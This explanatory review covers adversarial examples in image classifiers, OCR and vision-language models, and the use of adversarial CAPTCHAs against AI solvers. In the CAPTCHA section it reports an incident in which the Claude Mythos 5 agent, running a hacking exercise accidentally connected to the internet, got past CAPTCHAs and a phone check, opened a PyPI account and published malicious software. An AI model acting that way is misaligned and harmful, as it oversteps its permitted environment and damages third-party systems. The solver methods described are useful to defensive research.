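Here, a feature is any function that turns a picture into a number, such as a score for how furry an animal looks. With two classes, labelled *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, a feature *f* is useful if it tends to agree with the label, so that the average of *y* × *f*(*x*) is above zero. It is robust if the average stays above zero even after an attacker makes the most damaging change allowed. A useful, non-robust feature helps classify ordinary pictures, but an attacker can reverse its association with the label.

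Standard training rewards a network for correct answers, regardless of which features it uses to reach them. If a faint texture that no person notices predicts "cat" as well as the shape of an ear does, training rewards the network equally for using either.

A gain in accuracy could most clearly bring fragility if it came from relying on faint patterns that an attacker can reverse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one visible pattern identifies the animal 90% of the time and one faint pattern does so 95% of the time, with independent errors. A network that uses only the visible pattern scores 90%, and still scores 90% under attack if the attacker can make only changes too small to alter that pattern. A better network follows the faint pattern whenever the two disagree and scores 95%, but its accuracy under attack is zero if the attacker can always reverse the faint pattern.

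The mechanism applies only when the extra accuracy comes from patterns that an attacker can reverse within the budget. A network that improves by recognising ears from more angles gains accuracy without becoming more fragile. The mechanism also doesn't imply that accurate networks must be fragile. Ilyas and colleagues describe a dataset on which a classifier could be perfectly accurate and perfectly robust, but standard training produces an accurate, fragile one. In another of their settings, the two goals do conflict.

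### Training on the wrong labels

To test whether fragile patterns carry real information, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks completely mislabelled. They first trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10. Then they altered each training picture slightly until that network gave a chosen wrong answer, and used that answer as the picture's new label. They chose the wrong class at random in one version of the set, and in the other they always used the next class on the list, so every dog was labelled "frog". They limited the total change to each picture to an amount that, if spread evenly, would shift each colour value by about 2 on a scale of 0 to 255.

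A person looking at the second set would see dogs labelled "frog" and frogs labelled "horse". The team trained a network from scratch on these pictures alone and tested it on ordinary pictures with their true labels. They did the same with a simplified version of ImageNet that had nine animal groups.

| Training set | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on nine-group ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
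| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, random wrong labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, next class as label | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The 43.7% is the most informative of these numbers. Guessing would score 10%, and a network that had learned from the visible animals would score close to zero, because it would call every dog a frog. The new network could recognise real dogs only by learning whatever the attack had added to the pictures labelled "dog", so real photos of dogs must contain it too. The ImageNet result is harder to judge because dogs make up 118 of the 203 original classes behind the nine groups. On a test set with those proportions, always answering "dog" would score about 58%.

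The team also did the reverse, rebuilding the CIFAR-10 pictures to keep mainly the patterns used by an adversarially trained network and then training a new network on them in the ordinary way. The new network got 85.4% of ordinary pictures right, and about 48% under an attack that cut a normally trained network's accuracy to 4.5%. Changing the pictures alone had made it considerably more robust. When the team attacked a network trained this way for up to 2,500 steps, its accuracy leveled off, which matters because adversarial logit pairing had failed against longer attacks.

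These results show that fragile patterns can support a fair amount of accuracy by themselves. The report's mechanism, however, depends on how much they add to the accuracy of a network that already uses visible patterns, which these results don't measure. The closest figure in the paper is the 4.5-point gap in clean accuracy between the normally trained network (95.3%) and the adversarially trained one (90.8%). Fragile patterns may account for most of that gap, but adversarial training could also have lowered accuracy in other ways.

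### Bugs as well as features

The journal Distill published several replies to the paper in August 2019. In one of them, *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) pointed out that when the wrong labels are random, an attack can add a trace of visible patterns that a new network could learn from. This weakens the 63.3% result but not the 43.7% result, where the visible patterns point firmly to the wrong class.

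In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) trained a network on unaltered pictures whose labels were all wrong, and it too did well on ordinary tests. He concluded that the original experiment was one case of a model learning from another model's errors. The original team replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) that this was their own point. If a model mistakes a horse on grass for a frog because of the green background, a new model trained on that wrong label still learns that green goes with frogs, which is often true.

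The most damaging reply to a strong reading of the paper was Nakkiran's *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (2019). Nakkiran changed the attack so that each step pushed one network towards the wrong answer while keeping ten others on the right one. The new attack fooled its target 98.6% of the time but fooled a freshly trained network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for a standard attack. When he repeated the mislabelling experiment with these examples, the network trained on them got only 2.5% of ordinary pictures right. The changes had exploited quirks of a single network and carried almost no useful information about the classes.

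Nakkiran also trained a network that was easy to fool even though its data contained no fragile patterns. The network had to tell all-black pictures from all-white ones, with a little noise in the pixels, and 10% of the labels were wrong. A simple classifier could withstand changes of up to 0.9 on a scale from −1 to 1. The network was robust after one pass through the training pictures, but once it had memorised the wrong labels, a change of 0.01 flipped its answer on almost every test picture.

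Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had claimed only that removing the bugs wouldn't remove the problem, not that fragile patterns explain every adversarial example. Both sides' experiments support that narrower claim. Their results on transfer are also consistent, since the attack that taught a new network nothing also rarely worked on other networks. The distinction between bugs and fragile patterns matters here because memorising bad labels makes a network more fragile without making it better at recognising anything new, and that kind of fragility should shrink as training improves.

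Later researchers have questioned how distinct the fragile patterns are from those people use, and how useful they are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that many are small pieces of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) applies a harder test, whether a network can learn generally useful representations from fragile patterns alone, and concludes that these patterns are not real features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes attacks that use fragile patterns from "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots in one particular set of weights.

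### Making a text reader see the opposite word

Nobody had run this search on Google's number reader, but a few years later Song and Shmatikov (2018) used it to attack another text reader, Tesseract, in *Fooling OCR Systems with Adversarial Text Images*. Tesseract is a popular open-source program for optical character recognition (OCR), which turns pictures of text into text. Its new version used a neural network that read a whole line at once, while older programs had cut the line into characters first.

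Tesseract's network read whole lines, so its reading of each letter depended on the letters around it, and pasting in altered pictures of single letters didn't work. Careless changes to a line usually produced gibberish or made Tesseract reject the image. Song and Shmatikov therefore looked for pairs of words with similar spellings and opposite meanings, such as "hire" and "fire". With full knowledge of the network, they adjusted the picture of one word until Tesseract read the other. They tried 120 pairs in 16 font styles and succeeded between 79% and 97% of the time, depending on the style.

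Changes to two words in a digital image of an email about Afghanistan made Tesseract report that the United States would decrease its forces instead of increasing them. Other programs that relied on Tesseract's output also failed. A program that judged whether film reviews were favourable had classified 250 Rotten Tomatoes reviews correctly, but its accuracy fell to 5% when it read altered images of them through Tesseract. A person would have noticed little wrong with the images, and in an automated process there may be no one checking them.

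The attack needed the network's weights. Changes strong enough to survive printing and scanning were usually so large that Tesseract rejected the image as too noisy, though Song and Shmatikov succeeded with one altered word.

Follow-up work in 2020 included *Attacking Optical Character Recognition (OCR) Systems with Adversarial Watermarks* and *Adversarial Attacks on Binary Image Recognition Systems*. The second paper tested a slightly later version of Tesseract, 4.1.1, on 100 pictures of four-letter words that it had read correctly. For about half of them, flipping a single pixel made Tesseract read a different English word. The linear account explains little of this result, because it describes how thousands of tiny changes add up, and this attack made one large change at one point.

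Both sets of results are for versions of Tesseract 4 from 2020 or earlier. They aren't evidence about the vision-language models that now read text in images, which have different designs and far more training data.

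## Can altered images still keep machines out of CAPTCHAs?

Song and Shmatikov altered images to mislead a text reader, and a website could do the same to programs that try to solve its CAPTCHAs. Heavier distortion had made the puzzles harder for people as well as machines, but a perturbation that misleads a network and hardly bothers a person seemed to avoid that problem. As late as 2023, *A Survey of Adversarial CAPTCHAs on its History, Classification and Generation* (Xu, Yan and colleagues) called adversarial examples an "ideal solution" to the conflict between security and ease of use. The website would also have the advantage of moving second, if it knew which network the solver used.

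### How DeepCAPTCHA works

Osadchy, Hernandez-Castro and colleagues (2017), in *No Bot Expects the DeepCAPTCHA!*, built and tested a CAPTCHA of this kind. It shows one altered photo above a set of small, unaltered pictures, usually 12, and the visitor clicks the picture with the same kind of object. The photo is altered so that a network that sorts photos into the 1,000 ImageNet classes puts it in the wrong class. None of the small pictures belongs to that wrong class, so a bot that relies on its network finds no match.

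Ordinary perturbations weren't enough to stop bots, because a bot can clean up a picture before classifying it. A median filter replaces each pixel with the middle value of the pixels around it, which removes isolated specks. When the team altered ImageNet photos with the fast gradient sign method, a 5-by-5-pixel filter restored the correct label about 61% of the time. The filter succeeded only 16% of the time against the slower search that Szegedy and colleagues had used, but that search took two minutes per photo. On black-and-white digits, turning every pixel back to pure black or white undid at least 95% of the attacks. That is a problem for puzzles made of distorted words, and *Adversarial CAPTCHAs* (2019) notes that DeepCAPTCHA's method doesn't work for text.

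Osadchy and colleagues therefore made the filter part of the procedure for creating a puzzle:

1. Take a fresh photo that the network classifies confidently, and choose a wrong class at random.
2. Change the pixel values in small steps that raise the network's score for the wrong class, until the network chooses it with at least 80% confidence.
3. Apply the median filter and let the network classify the result.
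4. If the network gives the true class again, increase the step size and return to step 2. Otherwise, use the altered photo and discard the original, so that nobody can compare the two.

In one example, the network classified a photo of a Shetland sheepdog correctly with 67% confidence. Although a person still sees a dog, the network classified the altered photo as a tandem bicycle with 98% confidence and the filtered version as a chain-link fence with 15%.

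Each puzzle took about a second to make on a desktop computer. The team considered that fast enough, although they had also said a real service might need millions per second.

### Testing it on machines and people

Osadchy and colleagues wanted bots to pass no more than 1.5% of the time. They tried seven filters on 1,000 altered photos, and the best restored the correct label in 0.3% of cases. Switching to another network didn't help either. Three networks that the perturbations hadn't targeted, including AlexNet, got 56% to 61% of the original photos right but at most 0.1% of the altered ones. The perturbations transferred unusually well, but all of these networks had similar designs and had trained on the same photos.

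These tests were also harder than the puzzle. The network had to find the right class among 1,000, while a bot only has to choose among 12 pictures and would be right 8.3% of the time by clicking at random. This is why visitors have to solve two puzzles in a row, which cuts the success rate of guessing to 0.7%. The 0.1% figure doesn't rule out that a bot could beat random guessing by using its network only to rank the 12 options.

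For the human trial, the team recruited 472 people through a website for small paid jobs and gave each ten puzzles. The table shows the results for different numbers of pictures. The figures for two puzzles assume that success on one is independent of success on the other.

| Pictures to choose from | People solve one puzzle | People solve two in a row | Average time for two | Guessing solves two in a row |
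|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 89.2% | 79.5% | 12.1 s | 1.56% |
| 12 | 86.7% | 75.1% | 15.3 s | 0.69% |
| 16 | 80.0% | 64.0% | 16.7 s | 0.39% |
| 20 | 74.4% | 55.3% | 19.3 s | 0.25% |

The team chose 12 pictures because with eight, the success rate from guessing is slightly above the 1.5% limit. They had defined a usable CAPTCHA as one that more than 75% of people pass, in an average of 15 seconds. The 12-picture version barely meets the first condition, since about one visitor in four would fail, and it narrowly misses the second. The true failure rate may be higher, because the team left out 182 of the 4,720 answers, including those from very slow participants and from people who got almost everything wrong. Everyone in the trial saw altered photos, so it isn't clear how many mistakes came from the alterations rather than from unfamiliar objects.

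### Who labels the altered pictures

A bot's owner can also retrain the network on altered photos. Osadchy and colleagues tried this over five rounds, adding 2,000 altered photos each time. The retrained networks still misread about 92% of photos from earlier rounds and every newly altered one. The team also thought that retraining would cost the bot's owner more than the website. The owner would have to pay people to label the altered photos, since the network gets them wrong, while the website already has the correct labels.

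Salman and Bicakci (2026), in *CAPTCHAs in the Agentic Era*, found a way to get those labels without people. Their solver is for reCAPTCHA v2, the version of Google's service that asks visitors to select, say, every square with a bus in it. It combines a small, fast image detector from *Breaking reCAPTCHAv2* (Plesner, Vontobel and Wattenhofer, 2024) with an open vision-language model, which takes in images and text and answers in text. The detector recognises only the kinds of object it was trained on, while the vision-language model can also recognise others, such as boats and tractors.

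Salman and Bicakci then took the website's role and altered the pictures to fool the detector, with full knowledge of its weights and a perturbation budget of 4/255. The detector's accuracy fell from 83.1% to 0% on the altered pictures, while the vision-language model's fell only from 78.7% to 75.0%. The vision-language model was less accurate than the detector on unaltered pictures, so better recognition doesn't explain why its accuracy fell less. The perturbations exploited weaknesses of the detector that the vision-language model mostly didn't share.

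Since the vision-language model could still read the altered pictures, its answers could be used as labels to retrain the detector. With about 1,800 altered pictures labelled this way, the detector's accuracy on altered pictures recovered to 57%, and with about 10,800 it reached 65%. Perfect labels would have brought it to 71%. However, retraining lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures from 83% to 73%.

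Those tests used perturbations made for the old detector, but a real website would make new ones. Salman and Bicakci therefore simulated a year in which the website does this every month, using its own copy of the detector, which it retrains the way it expects the solver to. On average, the solver's detector got 58% of the newly altered pictures right before each retraining and 62% afterwards. The vision-language model's mistakes helped the solver. About 30% of the model's labels were wrong, and training on them made the solver's detector differ from the website's copy, so perturbations made for the copy worked poorly on the solver's detector. When the labels were perfect and the website could reproduce the training exactly, accuracy before retraining averaged only 28%.

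This undermines the cost argument for DeepCAPTCHA, because a bot's owner no longer has to pay people for labels. But in the study, the website's operator doesn't know that the solver includes a vision-language model and never aims a perturbation at it. The 75.0% therefore measures only how poorly an attack on the detector transfers, not how well vision-language models resist perturbations in general. The perturbations were also probably smaller than DeepCAPTCHA's, which are increased until a filter can't remove them.

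Broader models can have trouble with altered puzzles. Salman and Bicakci cite an earlier solver called Halligan, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, whose success rate fell by roughly 15 to 50 percentage points when its developers added distractions such as random noise or advertising banners. A website that designed perturbations for a popular vision-language model might therefore do much better than the one in the simulation, but it would also have to deal with every other model that a bot might use. Plesner and colleagues had made a similar objection to DeepCAPTCHA, saying that its perturbations needed tuning to each classifier. *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (2026), a survey of protective uses of perturbations, warns that a CAPTCHA that defeats a fixed recogniser may not withstand a solver whose owner knows about the defence and adapts to it.

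Perturbations can therefore still stop a recogniser that the website knows well, at least until the recogniser's owner retrains it. Neither DeepCAPTCHA's tests nor the 2026 study included attacks against the broader models, so they don't show whether perturbations can stop solvers in general.

### Recognising the picture and getting through

Perturbations interfere only with recognition. To get past a CAPTCHA, a bot also has to click in the right places before the puzzle expires, and many services check whether its behaviour looks human. Results for recent solvers seem to conflict partly because the tests combine these tasks in different ways. *CAPTURE* (2025) also reports that there are few comprehensive test sets for comparing vision-language models on CAPTCHAs.

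Two of the results come from news about individual models. In September 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a transcript in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to open an account on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?* (Schneier, 2026), published the same month, contrasts this attempt with unofficial reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had completed "I'm Not a Robot", a browser game made of CAPTCHA-like puzzles.

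| Solver | Test | Size of test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plesner's detector (2024) | Google's demonstration page for reCAPTCHA v2 | 50 to 100 runs per setting | Passed every run, except when all came from one network address |
| Halligan | 26 families of CAPTCHA | Not given by Salman and Bicakci | 60.7% overall, 68.0% on reCAPTCHA v2 |
| Salman and Bicakci's combined solver (2026) | Google's demonstration page for reCAPTCHA v2 | 100 sessions with 206 puzzles | Passed every session, and 87.9% of puzzles at the first attempt |
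| Claude Mythos 5 | Opening a PyPI account | One run | Passed after repeated failures |
| GPT-6 Astra | "I'm Not a Robot" | 48 levels, number of attempts unknown | Completed all levels, according to unofficial reports |

A program can pass reCAPTCHA every time without recognizing every image correctly, because reCAPTCHA offers another puzzle after a wrong answer. Plesner's detector classified only 82.4% of test pictures correctly. The number of puzzles it had to solve before passing depended heavily on things unrelated to recognition. The median was 13 when the mouse cursor didn't move, 5 when it moved along natural-looking curves, and 2 when the browser also had a real user's cookies and history. A human tester with the same browser setup also needed a median of 2. After 20 runs from the same network address, Google's service began serving puzzle after puzzle, and the team gave up after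 about 200.

The detector was the same throughout, so these differences came from Google's behavioural checks. Those checks slowed Salman and Bicakci's solver less, and it needed a median of two puzzles per session without a borrowed browsing history. Salman and Bicakci attribute this to a different way of controlling the browser. Both teams used Google's demonstration page, and a site whose operators expect attacks might have stricter checks.

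A solver's accuracy on individual pictures also doesn't reliably predict how many puzzles it will solve. Salman and Bicakci's combined solver classified 85.4% of individual test pictures correctly. If its errors were independent, it would get all nine pictures in a grid right only about 24% of the time, yet it solved 87.9% of live puzzles at the first attempt. The live puzzles were easier because the solver only had to decide whether each picture showed, for example, a bus, while the test made it choose among 16 classes. The results for altered images also cover only individual pictures, so they don't show how many live puzzles the solver would have passed if the pictures had been altered.

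Mythos 5's difficulties were only partly visual. The model was taking part in a hacking exercise that Anthropic had meant to keep offline, but a setup mistake left it connected to the internet. According to Infobae's *Anthropic revela el punto débil de sus agentes de IA rebeldes* (2026), hundreds of the transcript's 1,022 pages deal with CAPTCHAs. The model kept re-examining a set of shapes without settling on the odd one out, which suggests poor perception. But it also had trouble recognising that a CAPTCHA had opened in a new window, and one puzzle expired while it was still working. TechRadar's *Anthropic reveals rogue AI agents hate CAPTCHAs, just like you* reports that it finally passed when it completed the steps before its security token expired. It never solved a slider puzzle it had to pass to get a phone number, but it found an email provider that didn't require one. Despite these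 delays, according to Anthropic, it then opened the PyPI account and published malicious software, which 15 systems installed.

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in *CaptchaAgent* that if a model goes straight from a screenshot to a click, one missed object or wrong count can send the click to the wrong place. Their program first records the objects and their positions, then re-examines unclear areas before it acts. On a separate set of stored puzzles, it solved 9 to 12 percentage points more than an earlier solver running on the same three models. The gain came from making better use of the models' existing vision.

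The reports about GPT-6 Astra are harder to assess. The game doesn't protect anything, so there is little reason for it to check whether a player behaves like a person. One reader of Schneier's post pointed out that several levels require players to work out the rules. Even if the reports are true, they don't contradict Anthropic's transcript, which involved a different model and different puzzles. They also provide little evidence about perturbations, because finishing the game doesn't show how Astra would handle a picture altered specifically to fool it.

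## Are more accurate image classifiers easier to fool?

The CAPTCHA solvers differ in too many ways to show whether accuracy itself makes a recogniser easier to fool. A better test is to run the same attacks on many image classifiers that differ in accuracy. Two groups did this in 2016 and 2018, on largely the same networks, and reached opposite conclusions. All the networks were trained in the ordinary way on unaltered ImageNet photos.

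### Eight networks and three cheap attacks

Rozsa, Günther and Boult (2016), in *Are Accuracy and Robustness Correlated?*, compared eight classifiers whose accuracy on clean images ranged from 57% for AlexNet to 75% for ResNet-152. They attacked 10,000 pictures that all eight classified correctly, using three methods. The first was the fast gradient sign method, the second followed the same gradient but kept the size of each slope as well as its sign, and the third lowered the score of the correct class while raising that of the runner-up. Each attack set a direction of change, and they measured how far the picture had to move in that direction before the network's label changed.

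Fooling more accurate networks generally required larger changes to the image. The table shows the results of one attack on a photo of a tiger shark. The overall change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Largest change to any value (0 to 255) | Overall change |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 68.4% | 1 | 15.84 |
| GoogLeNet | 68.9% | 3 | 60.93 |
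| ResNet-50 | 72.9% | 5 | 111.43 |
| ResNet-152 | 74.9% | 9 | 165.93 |

The change that fooled ResNet-152 was about ten times the size of the one that fooled VGG-16, though a person wouldn't notice any of these changes. Rozsa and colleagues thought that better networks keep the classes further apart, so a picture has to change more before the network misclassifies it.

### Eighteen networks and stronger attacks

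In *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018) tested 18 ImageNet classifiers from seven design families. NASNet was the most accurate, at 82.7% on unaltered pictures, compared with 56.9% for AlexNet. The team attacked each network on the same 1,000 test pictures, except those it already got wrong, and tried to make it give a randomly chosen wrong label. One of their main attacks repeated the fast gradient sign method in small steps. Another, by Carlini and Wagner, searched for the smallest overall change that would produce the chosen label.

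These attacks succeeded almost every time on almost every network. An attacker with full access and no fixed budget could fool AlexNet and NASNet alike, so the networks differed only in the size of the change they required. For the repeated gradient attack, Su and colleagues fitted this line:

smallest change = 0.029 × ln(error rate) + 0.062

The error rate is the share of ordinary pictures that a network gets wrong, and the size of the change is the most that any pixel value is altered, on a scale from 0 to 1. The line gives a change of about 0.038 for AlexNet and 0.011 for NASNet, so fooling the more accurate network takes less than a third as much change. Each halving of the error rate reduces the required change by another 0.02. The relationship can't continue for long, because the line reaches zero at an accuracy of about 88% on ordinary pictures, where a network would make mistakes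 without any change to the picture.

The team also fitted the line to only six of the 18 networks, the ones that no other network beat on both accuracy and robustness (the "Pareto frontier"). On such a frontier, robustness always falls as accuracy rises, because a network that was worse on both counts wouldn't be on it. The downward slope therefore comes from how the team chose the six. The frontier does show that none of the more accurate networks matched AlexNet's robustness. If accuracy and robustness had risen together, the frontier would have consisted of a single network.

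Networks off the frontier fit the pattern less well. MobileNet-0.50, a small network for phones, had a clean accuracy of 59.1%, close to AlexNet's, but was one of the easiest to fool. Networks from the same family tended to be about equally robust regardless of size, which led Su and colleagues to conclude that design matters more than size. Within three of the families, fooling a deeper network required a slightly larger change to the most altered pixel value. The deeper ResNets were also more accurate, so accuracy and robustness rose together in that family.

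### Why the two studies disagree

Su's team found VGG-16 more robust than ResNet-152, and Rozsa's team found the reverse. Su's study included every design that Rozsa's team tested, though it used a revised version of the ResNets. Much of the disagreement must therefore come from how the teams measured robustness rather than from their choice of networks.

The two studies most likely disagree because their attacks differed. Rozsa's attacks computed a direction once, at the original picture, and then moved in a straight line. If a network's scores curve sharply, that line can miss the nearest wrong answer, and its length then overstates how much change an attacker needs. ResNet-152 may have looked robust for this reason, much as adversarial logit pairing did under a ten-step attack. Su's attacks recomputed the direction after every step, which should bring their figures closer to the true minimum,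 so the 2018 ranking is more credible on this point.

The choice of pictures may also have mattered. Rozsa's pictures came from the training set, and a network that has fitted its training pictures very closely may be harder to fool on those than on new ones. Su's main test used new pictures, but the selection differed slightly for each network. This could have made the accurate networks look easier to fool, because they also classify difficult, borderline pictures correctly. Su's team checked this with 327 pictures that all 18 networks classified correctly, and the trend stayed the same.

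Input size is harder to rule out as a cause. Rozsa's team gave every network pictures of the same size, while Su's networks took different sizes. Su's team adjusted for this by dividing the overall change by the number of pixels, but that overcorrects. If every pixel value moves by the same amount, the overall change grows only with the square root of the number of pixels. A network whose input is 1.5 times as wide and as tall would get a figure one third lower for the same change per pixel. The largest change to any one value doesn't have this problem, and it showed the same trend. But small changes add up over more pixels in a larger picture, so input size may still explain part of a network's apparent fragility.

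The average change needed to fool a network can also rank networks differently from an attacker's success rate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half the pictures fool network A after a change of 1 and the other half need a change of 9, while every picture fools network B after a change of 4. A has the higher average, 5 compared with 4. But an attacker with a budget of 3 fools A on half the pictures and B on none, while an attacker with a budget of 5 fools A on half and B on all of them. Neither network is more robust in general, but a study that reports only the average, or the success rate at only one budget, can make one appear so.

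### Making a network bigger

Comparing versions of a single design removes many of these complications. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) trained copies of Inception v3 with between half and twice the usual number of filters. Larger copies were consistently more accurate on clean pictures. The team measured robustness by dividing each network's accuracy on attacked pictures by its accuracy on clean ones. With ordinary training, networks of a middle size were the most robust, and the team suspected that the largest had begun to overfit. With adversarial training, larger networks were more robust to single-step attacks, and usually to repeated attacks as well.

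Adding layers to the ordinary network slightly raised its clean accuracy, from 78.4% to 78.7%, and its accuracy under a single-step attack with a budget of 16/255, from 29.5% to 31.6%. The gain under attack matters little in practice, because a repeated attack with the same budget cut the original network's accuracy to 0.7%.

*Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (Sun, Zhu and Lin, 2019) tested progressively wider versions of a small network on handwritten digits, house numbers and CIFAR-10. Wider networks were harder to fool with the fast gradient sign method and its iterative version, but not with the Carlini-Wagner attack. Gradients shrank as the networks widened, so the apparent gain looks like another case of gradient masking.

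The same study found that networks became easier to fool when they had to distinguish more classes, although the results were noisy and the study tested at most ten classes. This fits a suggestion by Su's team that learning to tell similar things apart, such as breeds of dog, makes a network more accurate but also more sensitive to small changes. Some of that extra fragility may be harmless, because an untargeted attack counts as successful even if it only makes the network mistake one breed of terrier for another, which few users would mind.

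More training data had a less regular effect. As Sun and colleagues enlarged the training set, robustness first fell and then rose, and with enough computer-generated pictures almost no attack worked. They believed this robustness was real, but gradient masking may explain some of it, because the networks had become so confident that their gradients nearly vanished. Experiments with far more real data haven't shown such a clear benefit.

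### Transformers and pre-training

Most recent image classifiers are either transformers, which cut a picture into patches and weigh every patch against the others, or convolutional networks redesigned along similar lines. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*, tested 55 networks of both kinds with AutoAttack, a standard strong white-box attack, on 1,000 ImageNet pictures. For each picture they searched for the smallest budget that caused a mistake, then plotted how many pictures each network still got right at every budget. From these curves, Liu and colleagues concluded that earlier researchers had disagreed over whether transformers are more robust than convolutional networks because they had tested at different budgets.

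Among networks with ordinary training, some of the more accurate ones lost accuracy faster as larger changes to the image were allowed. ViT, the original vision transformer, resisted large changes best, although its biggest version was only 75.2% accurate on unaltered images, compared with 83.4% for Swin, a newer transformer. That resembles the 2018 result. But VGG-19 was both less accurate and less resistant than ViT, so low accuracy alone did not make a network resistant.

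The most useful comparisons keep the design fixed and change only the training. Some networks learned first from ImageNet-21K, a collection of 14 million labelled pictures in about 21,000 classes. Others learned first from unlabelled pictures, either by filling in hidden parts of a picture (MAE) or by learning to recognise two altered copies of a picture as the same (MoCo v3). The table covers the largest version of each design that the team tested both with and without this pre-training. The column for shifted pictures averages scores on seven collections that differ from ordinary ImageNet photos, such as sketches, cartoons, and scenes with blur or bad weather.

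| Network and pre-training | Clean accuracy | Score on shifted pictures | Resistance to attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, ImageNet-21K | 75.2% → 85.8% | 19.8 → 46.2 | Better |
| ViT, MAE | 75.2% → 85.1% | 19.8 → 40.9 | Worse, especially at large budgets |
| Swin, ImageNet-21K | 83.4% → 85.1% | 32.0 → 40.5 | Worse |
| ResNet-50, MoCo v3 | 75.9% → 74.6% | 17.1 → 17.7 | Better |

The two rows for ViT are the strongest evidence here that accuracy doesn't determine robustness. Both kinds of pre-training raised the clean accuracy of the same design by about ten points, but one made it harder to fool and the other made it easier. Robustness seems to depend more on what a network learns than on how accurate it becomes. This fits the idea that higher accuracy reduces robustness only when the gain comes from patterns an attacker can reverse, though Liu and colleagues didn't test which patterns their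 networks used.

A determined attacker can fool all of the networks compared here. None of the ordinarily trained networks came close to the adversarially trained ones in robustness. Choosing the more robust of two ordinary classifiers may mean that an attack has to be more visible, but it rarely makes an attack impossible.

### Pictures that nobody has tampered with

Fog, a new camera or an unusual angle also makes a picture differ from the training photos, but unlike attacks, these changes aren't aimed at a particular network's weak points. Resistance to them followed accuracy much more closely than resistance to attack did. In the table, the score on shifted pictures rose wherever clean accuracy rose, even when the network became easier to attack. The ranking by clean accuracy was especially close to the results on pictures with added noise, blur or weather effects and on ObjectNet, which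 shows household objects against random backgrounds and from random angles.

Even the best of the 55 networks correctly classified only 31.6% of ObjectNet images, compared with 86.3% of ordinary ImageNet images. A classifier can therefore be far more reliable than its predecessors in bad weather and still fail to recognize a chair lying on its side.

ImageNet-A falls between natural change and attack, because its photos are unaltered but were chosen for being ones a ResNet-50 got wrong. ResNet-50 therefore gets only 0.1% of them right, while the largest Swin network with ImageNet-21K pre-training gets 61.0%. Better recognition is thus a real defence against an attacker who reuses photos that fooled an older system. The result doesn't cover an attacker who repeats the search on the newer network, but that attacker would have fewer mistakes to find, as Gilmer and his colleagues had argued.

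### Vision-language models and shared encoders

Many vision-language models contain an image encoder, a network that turns a picture into numbers for a language model to use. Improving the language model may not help against attacks on the picture. *Towards Adversarially Robust Vision-Language Models* (2024) compared models that had the same encoder but language models of 7 and 13 billion parameters, and found no apparent gain in robustness from the larger one. This is likely because the attack corrupts the encoder's output before the language model receives it. Sharper input pictures helped models with CLIP, a widely used encoder from OpenAI, on most tasks under stronger attacks, but for models with a different encoder the effect depended on the task.

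In *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025) compared LLaVA-1.5, which uses a CLIP encoder, with Meta's newer Llama 3.2 Vision. They asked each model 500 questions about photos and attacked it using an iterative gradient method with full access to the model.

| Budget | LLaVA-1.5 accuracy | Llama 3.2 Vision accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 87.4% | 42.8% |
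| 8/255 | 79.0% | 33.0% |
| 16/255 | 76.8% | 36.2% |
| 128/255 | 67.4% | 37.4% |
| 255/255 | 51.4% | 31.4% |

Fox and colleagues considered Llama more robust than LLaVA because its accuracy fell by at most about 10 percentage points, while LLaVA's fell by up to 36. But Llama started with lower accuracy. With a perturbation budget of 8/255, it lost 23% of its original accuracy and LLaVA lost 10%, so LLaVA was more robust by that measure. Llama's accuracy on unaltered images was also far below the 75.2% that Meta had reported, probably because of how Fox's team had set it up.

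The attack showed that both models can be fooled, but it was probably too weak to show which is easier to fool. A budget of 128/255 is enough to turn any photo into a plain grey rectangle, yet LLaVA still answered about two thirds of the questions correctly. Llama did better at 128/255 than at 8/255, which can't happen under the best possible attack, because an attacker with a large budget is free to use only part of it. Both models are also older and smaller than today's leading commercial ones.

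Comparing the encoders directly is also difficult. *Battle of the Backbones* (2023), a large comparison of pre-trained vision networks, notes that the released versions differ in training data, design and tuning all at once, which rules out an exact like-for-like test. Researchers largely assume that the ordinary CLIP encoder is fragile. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) uses a large CLIP encoder as its standard example of a non-robust one.

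Popular encoders also make black-box attacks easier. Su's team had found that most adversarial examples fooled only networks of the same family as the one they were made for, with the VGG networks as the main exception, so attackers who didn't know a target's design were at a disadvantage. *Reasoning Inconsistencies and How to Mitigate Them in Deep Learning* (2025) tested classifiers built on public pre-trained networks and found that an attacker who knew only which network a classifier was built on could make images that reliably fooled it. This worked much better than a strong black-box attack that could send the classifier many queries. A company that improves its classifier by adopting a well-known encoder may give attackers a close substitute to practise on, even if the new classifier does no worse than the old one under white-box attack.

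## Can an image classifier be both accurate and hard to fool?

Su and colleagues suspected that accuracy comes at the expense of robustness, but none of the networks they compared had been trained to resist attacks. Networks with such training are far more robust, but they usually recognise ordinary pictures less well. Researchers disagree about whether this loss is inherent in the task, and therefore unavoidable, or comes from current training methods and could be removed by better ones.

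### A task in which the two goals conflict

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, invented a simple task and proved that no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust on it. Each input has a label *y*, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and two kinds of feature:

- One strong feature equals the label with probability *p* and has the opposite sign otherwise.
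- Each of *d* weak features follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on η × *y*, where η is a small number.

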